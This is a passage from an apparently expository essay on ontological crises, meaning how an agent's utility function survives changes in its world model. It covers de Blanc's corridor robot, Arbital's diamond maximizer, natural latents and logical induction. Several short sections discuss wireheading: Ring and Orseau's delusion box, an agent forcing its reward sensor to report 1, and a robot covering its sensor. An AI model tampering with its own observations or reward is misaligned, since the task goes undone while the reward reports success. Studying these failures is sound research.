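U(right) = 0.108 · 1 + 0.892 · v

U(left) = 0.108 · 0.01 + 0.892 · (0.99w + 0.01v).

| Missing utilities | U(right) | U(left) |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1, w = 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| v = 0, w = 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The robot should stay where it is if the goal was the right end, and move left if the goal was the fourth cell from the left. More crossings would make it more confident that there are five cells, but no reading would be evidence for v or w.

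De Blanc's idea of merging uncertainty about models and uncertainty about states into a single large model would give the robot nine states, four from one program and five from the other. The programmer would have assigned utilities to only some of these states, and de Blanc would like the agent to generalise to the rest. The merger therefore replaces a missing utility function with an incomplete one, and conditioning can move nearly all the robot's belief to states that have no assigned utility.

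A programmer might fill every gap with the same number, such as zero. Then the five-cell program adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so it can't affect the choice. The robot will act as if it were certain of the four-cell program, which it thinks is probably false.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia, illustrates this with an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact because the amount of diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article distinguishes two obstacles. The programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find the carbon atoms in the agent's model.

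An agent with a prior over programs, such as AIXI, faces the second obstacle, as the robot did with "cell 4". Its programmers understand each program's predictions of what the webcam will send, but they have no general rule for finding diamonds in the program's internal workings, even if the program simulates every atom in detail.

One could avoid this by allowing only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical, indivisible atoms, so that the utility function applies to all of them. But experiments in our universe would soon reveal nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest remaining explanation might be that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam's input. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer. Arbital notes that an agent that gives worlds made of quarks no probability behaves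 just like one that gives them all the same utility.

### Translating the corridor

De Blanc's way to fill the gaps is to translate the utility function. The translation uses a stochastic map φ, which assigns to each cell of the new model a probability distribution over the cells of the old one. If φ(i, j) is the probability that new cell j corresponds to old cell i, the new utility of cell j is

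u′(j) = Σᵢ u(i) · φ(i, j).

There is also a map from old cells to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so call it ψ. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict a move in the five-cell corridor using only the four-cell model, one takes three steps:

1. Use φ to translate the starting cell into old cells.
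2. Make the move in the old model.
3. Use ψ to translate the result back into new cells.

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the matrices that describe action x in the old and new models. Together, the three steps give the matrix ψT₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Simulating the old model with the new one requires φT₁ˣψ to be close to T₀ˣ. Readings need no translation back because both models use the same sensor. A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of the readings in each cell, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁ψ should be close to A₀.

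De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, added up over the columns of the matrices, and looks for the maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The paper's printed formula mistakenly has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ in the two sensor terms. This conflicts with the paper's own explanation, and the products are undefined. In the first, A₀φ has three rows, one for each reading, but ψ can only multiply a matrix with four rows, one for each old cell.

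In the corridor, every move and reading is deterministic, so each divergence is −log of the probability that the simulation gives to the true outcome. This is enough to determine how φ should match the end cells. If φ matched new cell 4 to old cell 4, the old model would predict the reading "right end" where the true reading is "neither". It would give the true reading a probability of zero, making the mismatch infinite. The middle cells all give the same reading, so matching them depends more on the moves.

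De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making changes that reduced the total. It got stuck at several different maps that no small change could improve, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. This is φ, with a column for each new cell:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
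| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And this is ψ, with a column for each old cell:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Only old cell 4 had any value, so the new utilities are the bottom row of φ, which is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The robot should go to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the new utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The robot would have headed for new cell 4 and rated the middle cell about half as good. It is much less obvious that anyone wanted this.

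Even the best maps simulate some moves badly. For example, moving right from new cell 3 takes the robot to new cell 4. The simulation starts with probability split about equally between old cells 2 and 3, moves right to old cells 3 and 4, and translates the result back to new cells. It gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 · 0.715 = 0.36, and new cell 5 about 0.50.

De Blanc also checks how much information a round trip preserves, and finds that one can nearly recover the starting point in either direction. Going from old cells to new ones and back, each middle cell returns to itself about 85 per cent of the time. (The printed matrix for this trip gives 0.137 as the probability of going from old cell 3 to old cell 1, but the two maps imply 0.001, and 0.137 would make that column add up to 1.136.) The trip from new cells to old ones and back loses more information. The new middle cell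 returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time, so "nearly" overstates the recovery in that direction.

Two robots have the same prior and the same two corridor programs. One uses de Blanc's map. The other matches the cells from the left, so new cell 4 inherits the utility of old cell 4 and new cell 5 gets zero. The robots condition on the same readings and always agree on every probability, but the first stands at the right end and the second stops one step short of it.

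To translate its old goal into a new ontology, an agent needs a standard for deciding which new states correspond to which old ones, and conditioning does not supply one. De Blanc's standard is that each model should simulate the other, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent should want whatever plays the role of the old goal in the new model.

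That second assumption can fail even when both models are well understood. When the diamond-making agent discovers neutrons, it learns that some carbon atoms, those of carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon atoms. They form the same bonds but are heavier. Arbital compares asking whether they count as carbon to asking whether chimpanzees count as people. Even if the agent knew everything about carbon-14, that knowledge would not settle whether to make diamonds from it, just as fully understanding a chimpanzee's brain would not settle how much we should care about the chimpanzee.

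### Goals about readings

A goal that concerns only the agent's own actions and observations, such as AIXI's goal of collecting reward, needs no translation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of such goals. Their agent can use any continuous utility function over complete histories of actions and observations. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision.

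Without this condition, there may be no best way to act. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

A small version of the original problem remains here, because the universal prior includes programs that stop producing observations, and a utility function defined on endless histories assigns no value to a history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to assign one. The agent can treat the end of the history as its own death and count only the rewards already received, or it can treat the program as leaving what comes next unspecified and prepare for the worst continuation.

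The choice can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 has a one-in-two chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on.

| | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The end is death | 1 | 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3 |
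| The future is unknown, and at worst pays 1 at every step | 1 | 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/3 |

An agent that expects death should always choose 1, and one that assumes the worst possible continuation should always choose 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. A programmer can see and fill this gap before switching the agent on, but cannot do the same for an ontology that nobody has thought of.

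The larger problem is that the agent may control its readings instead of the world. A robot that wants the reading "right end" can tape a picture of the right-hand wall over its sensor and stop walking. In a similar example from Arbital, an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds might build a machine that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) presents Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. An agent using the box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, compared with an average reward of r < 1 without it. Choosing the box is worth at least P, while not choosing it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r = 0.9, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds about 0.91, and if the box is real, the agent can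 bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek knowledge instead of reward will not consistently choose the box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward an agent earns from the reward it observes. A judge at a chess match might look at the board and send 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent has set its reward sensor to always report 1, it observes 1 even after losing. Its goal of maximizing observed reward is still well defined, but it no longer has anything to do with chess. Percept-based goals avoid ontological crises because they are defined over what the agent observes, not over the objects in its model of the world.

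### Goals about propositions

In Savage's theory, utilities belong to outcomes, and every state has to specify one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which utilities belong to propositions directly, as probabilities do. For incompatible propositions X and Y that are not both impossible, the theory requires

U(X or Y) = (P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

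In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it might be true. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* recommends this theory over what it calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent assigns a computable utility to every complete physical configuration of the universe. Under reductive utility, an agent that cares about beauty needs a function that can identify beauty from an arrangement of quarks. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, propositions about tables have the same standing as propositions about quarks. There need not be any complete worlds, since the agent may always be able to describe a situation in more detail.

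Suppose you get 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if you never press it. A computer can't calculate the utility of a complete history by reading it day by day, because no finite number of days without a press shows that you never will. The function is also discontinuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's theory excludes it. Demski points out that you need only a probability that you will press the button to calculate your expected utility. If you start with 1/2 for never, 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on, the probability that you will ever press it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one day without a press and 1/5 after two. Your expected utility falls from 0 to −3.3 and then to −6.

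A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay doubts that this works in general. Suppose that at the beginning of time someone picks a random program, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can calculate the probabilities of what happens up to any given day, but not the probability that the button ever goes down.

The theory helps if the robot already values the proposition "I am at the right end", which still makes sense in a corridor with five cells. But in the robot's old model, that proposition was true in exactly the same state as "I am in cell 4" and "I am three steps from the left end", and all three had a utility of 1. With five cells, they are no longer all true in the same state, and the robot has to decide which one keeps the utility of 1. The same question arises in Mahtani's example of the singer in the shower, where "Bob" and "a tenant"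 stopped being interchangeable when a second tenant became possible.

Suppose the robot does value "the right end", with a utility of 1, and now splits it according to the length of the corridor. Given that it is at the right end, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the corridor having four cells and 0.1 to it having five. The averaging rule allows both versions of the right end to have a utility of 1. It also allows 1.05 for the four-cell version and 0.55 for the five-cell version, because 0.9 · 1.05 + 0.1 · 0.55 = 1. Once the robot has become sure that there are five cells, only the utility of the five-cell version matters to it, and the old utility doesn't determine that value.

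The reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that ontology is a real problem for utility functions, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their utilities change as it learns. The theory does not require the agent to evaluate ultimate states, which helps an agent that doesn't know what those states are, but it does not ensure that the propositions survive a change of ontology.

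### Goals in high-level terms

People rarely seem to lose their goals when their theory of physics changes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything humans value seems to belong to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs and not just atoms. On this view, we can keep our values when our account of the lowest level changes completely, because we never defined them in terms of that level.

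Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or that warmth is real and made of moving particles. The article recommends the second response.

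Logic does not force anyone to follow this norm. Arbital acknowledges that an agent that has stopped caring about warmth can be just as consistent as one that now cares about moving particles. Its argument is meant for people who have not yet settled the matter and would presumably rather not end up valuing nothing.

A LessWrong discussion, *which values are stable under ontology*, makes the stronger claim that changes of ontology do no harm to our values at all. We didn't stop valuing people when we learned they were collections of atoms and not immortal souls. Someone who loses faith in God may find that they really valued a sense of purpose, or having true beliefs, and can pursue that directly. But we can reinterpret any lost value as a value for something that still exists, so it is hard to see what could count against this argument. It also gives little help to an agent whose goal is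 a fixed formula, because that goal is what the programmer wrote down, not some deeper wish behind it.

Some high-level quantities provably carry over. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between the two observables. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever Bob's variable may be. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure of this exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

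- Mediation: given the variable, the two observables are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: one can work out the variable from either observable alone.

The proof has two directions. If Alice can compute her variable from either observable alone, it is information that the two observables share. All the information they share must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either observable as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must be computable from his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

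Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Each large region has the same temperature, so it can be measured in any of them, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant regions are independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's example, in which an agent has to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature while its model of the world changes from classical to quantum physics.

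If the robot has two perfect sensors, a camera and a bumper, that always agree on "left end", "right end" or "neither", then its position, described in those three terms, meets both conditions. Any model that fully accounts for the agreement between the sensors must therefore contain something that determines whether the robot is at the right end. "The robot is in cell 3" fails the redundancy condition because neither sensor distinguishes cell 3 from cell 2, so such a model might not contain anything that determines whether a goal of standing in cell 3 has been met.

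Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the two models agree about the observables, but an agent usually changes its ontology because the old model predicted something badly. In that case, the theorem can cover only the observables on which the two models still agree. Many pairs of observables also have no variable that meets both conditions, even approximately. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no general way to find it inside an unfamiliar program.

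High-level terms can also change. In an Arbital example, the people who valued warmth had always counted the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing. When they discover that the two are physically different, the default is to go on valuing both. But if the discovery also changes how they feel about the two kinds of heat, it is less obvious which should inherit the value of warmth. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like to explain what happens to values if the high level itself shifts radically.

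### A guess that later rewards correct

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, handle a state the agent did not know existed by giving it the average value of the states the agent already knows. A state's value is an estimate of the total reward the agent can collect from there until the end of the episode. If the agent knows three states with values of 2, 4 and 9, it starts a fourth at 5. While in the new state, the agent takes the action that has looked best on average in the states it knows.

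Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then leaves it. To prove that the agent learns well, they assume what they call the homeland condition, which is that, with high probability, no unknown state is more valuable than the average known one.

The homeland condition matters because the method relies on optimism, meaning that its estimates of value should never be too low. An agent that overestimates a state visits it, receives less than expected and lowers the estimate, but an agent that underestimates a state may stay away and never discover the error. Under the homeland condition, the average of optimistic estimates for known states is also high enough for an unknown one. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying this average by any number below 1 could break the guarantee.

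They also assume that every action has at least a small chance of leading from any state to any other. With high probability, the agent then meets all the states within the first 1,000 of a million episodes. Under these assumptions, the reward it loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Discovering states along the way adds a term to the bound on this loss, but that term grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

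The robot's corridor violates both assumptions. The robot can step only to a neighbouring cell, and if the reward is at the right end, the unknown fifth cell is better than every cell the robot knows. The proof would not apply, although the agent might still learn. A poor initial guess does not have to last, because when the agent first tries an action in a new state, Zhu and colleagues replace the guess for that action with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state.

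De Blanc's robot has no such chance to correct itself. Suppose it keeps the old utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the first four cells and gives the fifth their average, 1/4. It will walk to the fourth cell and stay there, one step short of the right end. Even if it visits the fifth cell, it will find a wall and the reading "right end", neither of which conflicts with a utility of 1/4. In Zhu and colleagues' model, experience can prove a value wrong because the value predicts future reward. The robot's utility function is the standard by which it judges what it finds, so it makes no prediction that experience could contradict.

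Zhu and colleagues' agent can correct its guesses because its goal, collecting reward, stays the same when it discovers new states. Goals of this kind can lead an agent to tamper with its sensors. A robot with a goal about the corridor itself would need someone else to correct its utilities, and it might ask its programmers what they meant. But Arbital points out that the robot needs a concept of its programmers to do this. If it identifies them as beings made of carbon atoms and then learns that the world is made of quantum fields, it has to translate "programmer" into its new ontology before it can ask.

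## Whether embedded agents face such crises again and again

A robot that has worked out what "programmer" means in its new ontology may have to do so again in the next one. Demski and Garrabrant list ontological crises among the problems of embedded agents, which are part of the world they model and smaller than it. Their account suggests an argument that such an agent will never be free of crises:

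1. An embedded agent is smaller than its world.
2. Its model of the world therefore always leaves something out.
3. It therefore keeps replacing its ontology.
4. Its goals therefore keep losing their definition.

The first claim is true by definition, but none of the later claims follows from the one before it alone. An agent can keep learning forever without changing its ontology, and it can keep changing its ontology forever without having a crisis.

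| What never ends | Example | Does the goal stay defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Someone keeps carrying the robot to an unknown cell, and it works out where it is each time | Yes |
| Changes of ontology | The robot keeps dividing its cells into smaller ones | Yes |
| Crises | The corridor keeps turning out to have cells that the robot had not allowed for | No |

### A model inside the world it describes

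To model its world in every detail, an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. For example, a robot with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ memory states. If the world consists of that memory and a single light switch, the world can be in 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the robot cannot have a different memory state for each one.

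The count still allows a short description of a large world. One line of text can describe a corridor with a million identical cells, and a program can even contain its own complete source code. But the robot lacks room to keep track of every way things might be.

Some worlds also can't be modeled accurately, however large the model. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Game theorists avoid paradoxes like this by letting players choose at random. Reflective oracles, a more general device, also give random answers when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. They allow agents to reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world, but only if the agents have unlimited processing power.

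An embedded agent's model must therefore be incomplete, but an incomplete model can still be correct. Savage's small worlds ignore some distinctions but still include the truth. A four-cell model of a four-cell corridor may omit the colour of the walls and still give the right probability for every reading. Demski and Garrabrant draw the stronger conclusion that the true universe is not in the agent's hypothesis space. That follows if a hypothesis must describe the world in full and the agent must store that description. As an exception, they note that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

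### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

Conway's Game of Life is a world of this kind. It is an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, so a pattern on the grid could in principle be an agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the game as an example of a world that could contain an agent.

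Such an agent could know both rules. Its ontology would then be final at the lowest level, since no discovery could reveal a third kind of cell. But it would have no room to store the whole grid, and even with a full description of the starting pattern, it might not know whether a given cell would be alive after a million steps.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. A standard Bayesian agent has none, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it is certain of. Demski and Garrabrant explain why giving mathematical statements probabilities and conditioning on each new proof fails. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent conditions on more and more true mathematics, its beliefs swing wildly instead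 of settling on reasonable estimates.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different method, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method by comparing it to a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can earn unlimited profits from it with limited risk.

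Suppose statement A implies statement B, but the reasoner prices A at 60 cents and B at 40. A trader who notices the implication can sell a share in A, buy one in B, and keep the 20-cent difference. If A is true, so is B, and the dollar the trader collects on B covers the dollar owed on A. If A is false, the trader owes nothing. A trader who could do this forever would make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering such prices. In the limit, its probability for A is no higher than its probability for B.

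On any given day the reasoner's prices may still be inconsistent, which a Bayesian agent's probabilities never are. The prices also change as the reasoner computes, even if it observes nothing. Demski and Garrabrant describe such updates as non-Bayesian. But the formal language stays the same throughout, so the reasoner never adds a statement it could not express before. An agent can therefore keep revising its beliefs forever, by a method other than conditioning, without changing its ontology. If the agent in the Game of Life wants to keep a certain cell alive, that goal stays well defined however little the agent knows about how to achieve it.

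Goals that refer to larger patterns are less secure. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An agent that wants as many gliders as possible may have to decide whether a glider counts while it is colliding with something else, and neither rule of the game determines the answer. An embedded agent needs such high-level concepts because it can't follow every cell. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other, so an agent that knows the true laws can still keep revising its ontology at higher levels.

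### Why a small agent might never stop learning

The work of Lewandowski and colleagues supports the idea that an embedded agent should keep learning. They begin from the big world hypothesis, which holds that an agent too small to learn a perfect fixed solution should continually adapt. In their model, the agent is a finite region of a larger computation, with inputs, outputs and an internal state that it updates by a rule. They prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity, so it cannot produce certain sequences of inputs and outputs.

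They measure an agent's ability to adapt by a quantity they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that does so when given y as input. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. The values below are rough estimates for a robot's next 1,000 moves.

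| Behaviour | Bits needed without the past | Bits needed with the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right in turn | Few | Few | Low |
| Each move decided by a coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | Low |
| Repeating the last 1,000 patternless moves | 1,000 | Few | Nearly 1,000 |

The robot must store about 1,000 bits to repeat the moves unaided, which shows why a larger memory allows more interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on an agent's maximum interactivity that depend on its capacity. But the robot in the last row could replay the same recording forever and score highly without learning anything new, so this version of the measure doesn't show that an agent has to keep learning.

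That result uses a second version, which depends on the agent's own predictions. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future observations and actions. One copy of the predictor stops learning now, while another continues to learn. Interactivity is then roughly

Σ (squared error of the frozen copy − squared error of the learning copy).

If the agent stops learning, the two copies are identical and the sum is zero. An agent that seeks interactivity therefore does worse if it stops. This result depends largely on the objective, which rewards learning directly. A robot whose only goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor can stop learning once it gets there.

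Lewandowski and colleagues also ran experiments with an agent that observes only its own actions. The agent has a linear predictor, and a neural network chooses its actions. For that network, they compared a deep linear one, whose layers only multiply and add, with a deep nonlinear one, whose layers also replace negative numbers with zero. The linear network learned to produce a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short stretch, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it for longer. The nonlinear network failed to produce any predictable structure, and its interactivity collapsed.

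Making the linear network wider increased its interactivity slightly, while making it deeper increased interactivity a great deal and also made it oscillate more. These results suggest that endless learning is difficult as well as useful, since one of the two networks couldn't sustain it even when the agent controlled everything it observed. But Lewandowski and colleagues chose the objective and kept it the same in every run, so the experiments test how well an agent keeps pursuing a given goal, not whether that goal loses its meaning.

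### When changes of model come to an end

An agent whose memory never grows cannot keep adopting new ontologies forever. If it has 20 bits for storing its current model, it can distinguish at most 2²⁰ models, or about a million. Once it has used them all, it must either stop changing models or return to one it has used before. It can keep switching among old models forever, like the agent that alternated between two wrong models of its rewards.

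Halpern and colleagues give conditions under which the changes stop. If nothing in the world is random and the agent has a finite list of models that includes the true one, each observation either fits every model the agent currently considers possible or rules out at least one of them. The agent never rules out the true model or brings back a model it has ruled out, so a list of N models allows at most N − 1 changes of belief. A robot with four-cell, five-cell and six-cell models can change its mind at most twice.

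The agent then reaches what Halpern and colleagues call a steady state, in which its best action produces only observations it already expects. Its beliefs can still be false, as they are for the tribe with the dawn ritual, which is also in a steady state.

Embedded agents are unlikely to meet all these conditions. If the world is random, the proof no longer works and an agent may keep switching models. If the list omits the true model, the agent may exhaust the list and need a new one. The theorem limits the number of changes within one list but not the number of lists. Still, it shows that an agent that replaces one model will not necessarily keep replacing models forever.

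### Endless refinement without a crisis

Suppose the agent does keep changing its ontology. Whether its goals survive depends on which kind of change it keeps making.

Let S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on be its successive state spaces, and suppose that every change is a refinement. Each state in Sₙ is then a version of exactly one state in Sₙ₋₁, and a function qₙ takes it back to that earlier state. Applying these functions in turn leads from any state in Sₙ to a single state in S₀. If u₀ is the original utility function, the agent can define

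uₙ(s) = u₀(q₁(q₂(… qₙ(s) …))).

This gives every state at every stage a utility, so a crisis never occurs.

The stages also fit together into one limiting space. A state in this space is an endless list (s₀, s₁, s₂, …), with one entry from each stage, in which every entry is a version of the one before it. In symbols, qₙ(sₙ) = sₙ₋₁ for every n. The original utility function extends to the whole space:

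u∞(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = u₀(s₀).

The utility depends only on the first entry, so nothing the agent adds later can leave it undefined.

The robot could follow this pattern by repeatedly cutting every cell in half. After ten rounds, its four cells would have become 4,096, and the 1,024 inside the old cell 4 would each have a utility of 1. Each endless list of nested cells narrows down to a point in the corridor. The robot would change its ontology infinitely many times and never complete its model, but it would always know what counted as reaching its goal.

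For this to work, the robot needs only the function from each stage back to the previous one, not the limiting space itself. It doesn't need to keep its old probabilities either, but if it keeps them, an observer could describe all its learning as conditioning within the limiting space. The result doesn't imply that the robot should remain satisfied with its old goal. Similarly, someone who has just thought of language difficulty need not go on valuing all French thrillers equally.

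Repeated crises therefore require repeated changes of other kinds. An expansion adds states that match no old state, so the chain of functions does not cover them. A re-carving provides no function at all. A coarsening causes trouble if it merges states that had different utilities, but a finite list of states cannot keep shrinking forever. If the agent alternates between splitting states and merging the pieces in new ways, each split and merger pair may amount to a re-carving.

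A small memory forces an agent to merge states. If the robot has room for only four states, it must give up another distinction to tell the two halves of cell 4 apart. It can merge cells 1 and 2, which both have a utility of 0, and keep its goal. An agent whose goal is either achieved or not needs only one distinction to preserve it, which takes one bit of memory. For a utility function with k different values, log₂ k bits, rounded up to a whole number, are enough. The agent may have to give up distinctions that help it plan, but lack of space alone need not make its goal undefined.

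A goal loses its definition when the agent finds that its old categories were mistaken, either because they left out a case or because they divided the world in the wrong places. A small agent is more likely to have overlooked something, but if its categories are sound, it may only need to refine them. An agent's size therefore does not determine how often its goals will lose their definition.

One way to protect an agent against ontological crises is to give it a goal about its sensor readings. This protection is weaker for an embedded agent, because its sensors are ordinary parts of the world and can break or change. If an engineer replaces the robot's three-way sensor with a meter that measures the distance to the wall, the robot has to decide which distances count as the reading "right end". De Blanc leaves open what should happen if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors.

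### Losses that accumulate and concepts that last

When an agent has to re-carve its world repeatedly, small errors of translation can add up. Suppose the robot keeps moving between the four-cell and five-cell models, perhaps because the simpler one is faster to use. Each time, it translates its utilities with de Blanc's maps and discards the previous version. If its original goal was to stand in old cell 3, its utilities for the four old cells change as follows:

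| Round trips | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.855 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.578 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.427 | 0.482 | 0 |

After ten round trips, the robot barely prefers cell 3 to cell 2, because the difference in value between them has fallen from 1 to about 0.055. If its goal had been cell 2, the difference would have fallen to about 0.014. A goal of standing at the right end would have survived all ten trips, because the maps match each end of one corridor to the same end of the other.

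The robot could avoid most of this loss by storing its original utility function and translating directly from it each time. Whenever it returned to the four-cell model, it could use the original numbers. Errors would not accumulate, but the robot would need memory for the old model and a direct map from that model to each later one.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about hidden variables identifies concepts for which such a direct map must exist. They call a variable a natural latent if it meets the theorem's two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They also prove an approximate version, which is more useful because exact cases are rare.

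In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree, unless the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that majority, twice the figure for someone who saw the second batch.

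The same bound holds for any other hidden variable that makes the two batches independent, if the model containing it makes the same predictions about the flips. The theorem compares each new model directly with the original concept, so the bound is the same for the hundredth theory of the coin as for the first. The robot's errors, in contrast, grew with every trip.

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents in systems that scramble some details quickly and conserve others. If a robot wanders at random in one of two sealed corridors, its position now reveals little about its position tomorrow except which corridor it will be in. The variable "which corridor" should therefore survive many changes in how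 the robot models its movements.

Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proves that whenever a random hidden variable approximately meets the conditions, some variable computed from the observables does too, with an error at most 1,771 times as large. A later computer-checked proof reduced that factor to 96, so if the random variable's total error is 0.001 bits, the computed one's is at most 0.096 bits. The factor cannot be reduced below 1.948. An agent looking for durable concepts can therefore restrict its search to functions of what it observes, although the guarantee is still weak unless the original errors are very small.

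### The record of abandoned theories

Scientists have replaced their ontologies many times. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful but whose central objects do not exist, such as phlogiston, the fluid called caloric that supposedly made things hot, and the ether that supposedly carried light. These cases are the basis for the pessimistic induction, the argument that because so many successful theories were wrong about what exists, the theories we accept now are probably wrong about it too.

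Some philosophers reply that the structure of a theory often survives even when its objects do not. John Worrall's main example, from 1989, is the physics of light. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced those vibrations with electric and magnetic fields but led to the same equations. For light that strikes glass with a refractive index of 1.5 straight on, both theories predict that the surface reflects

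((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))² = 0.04,

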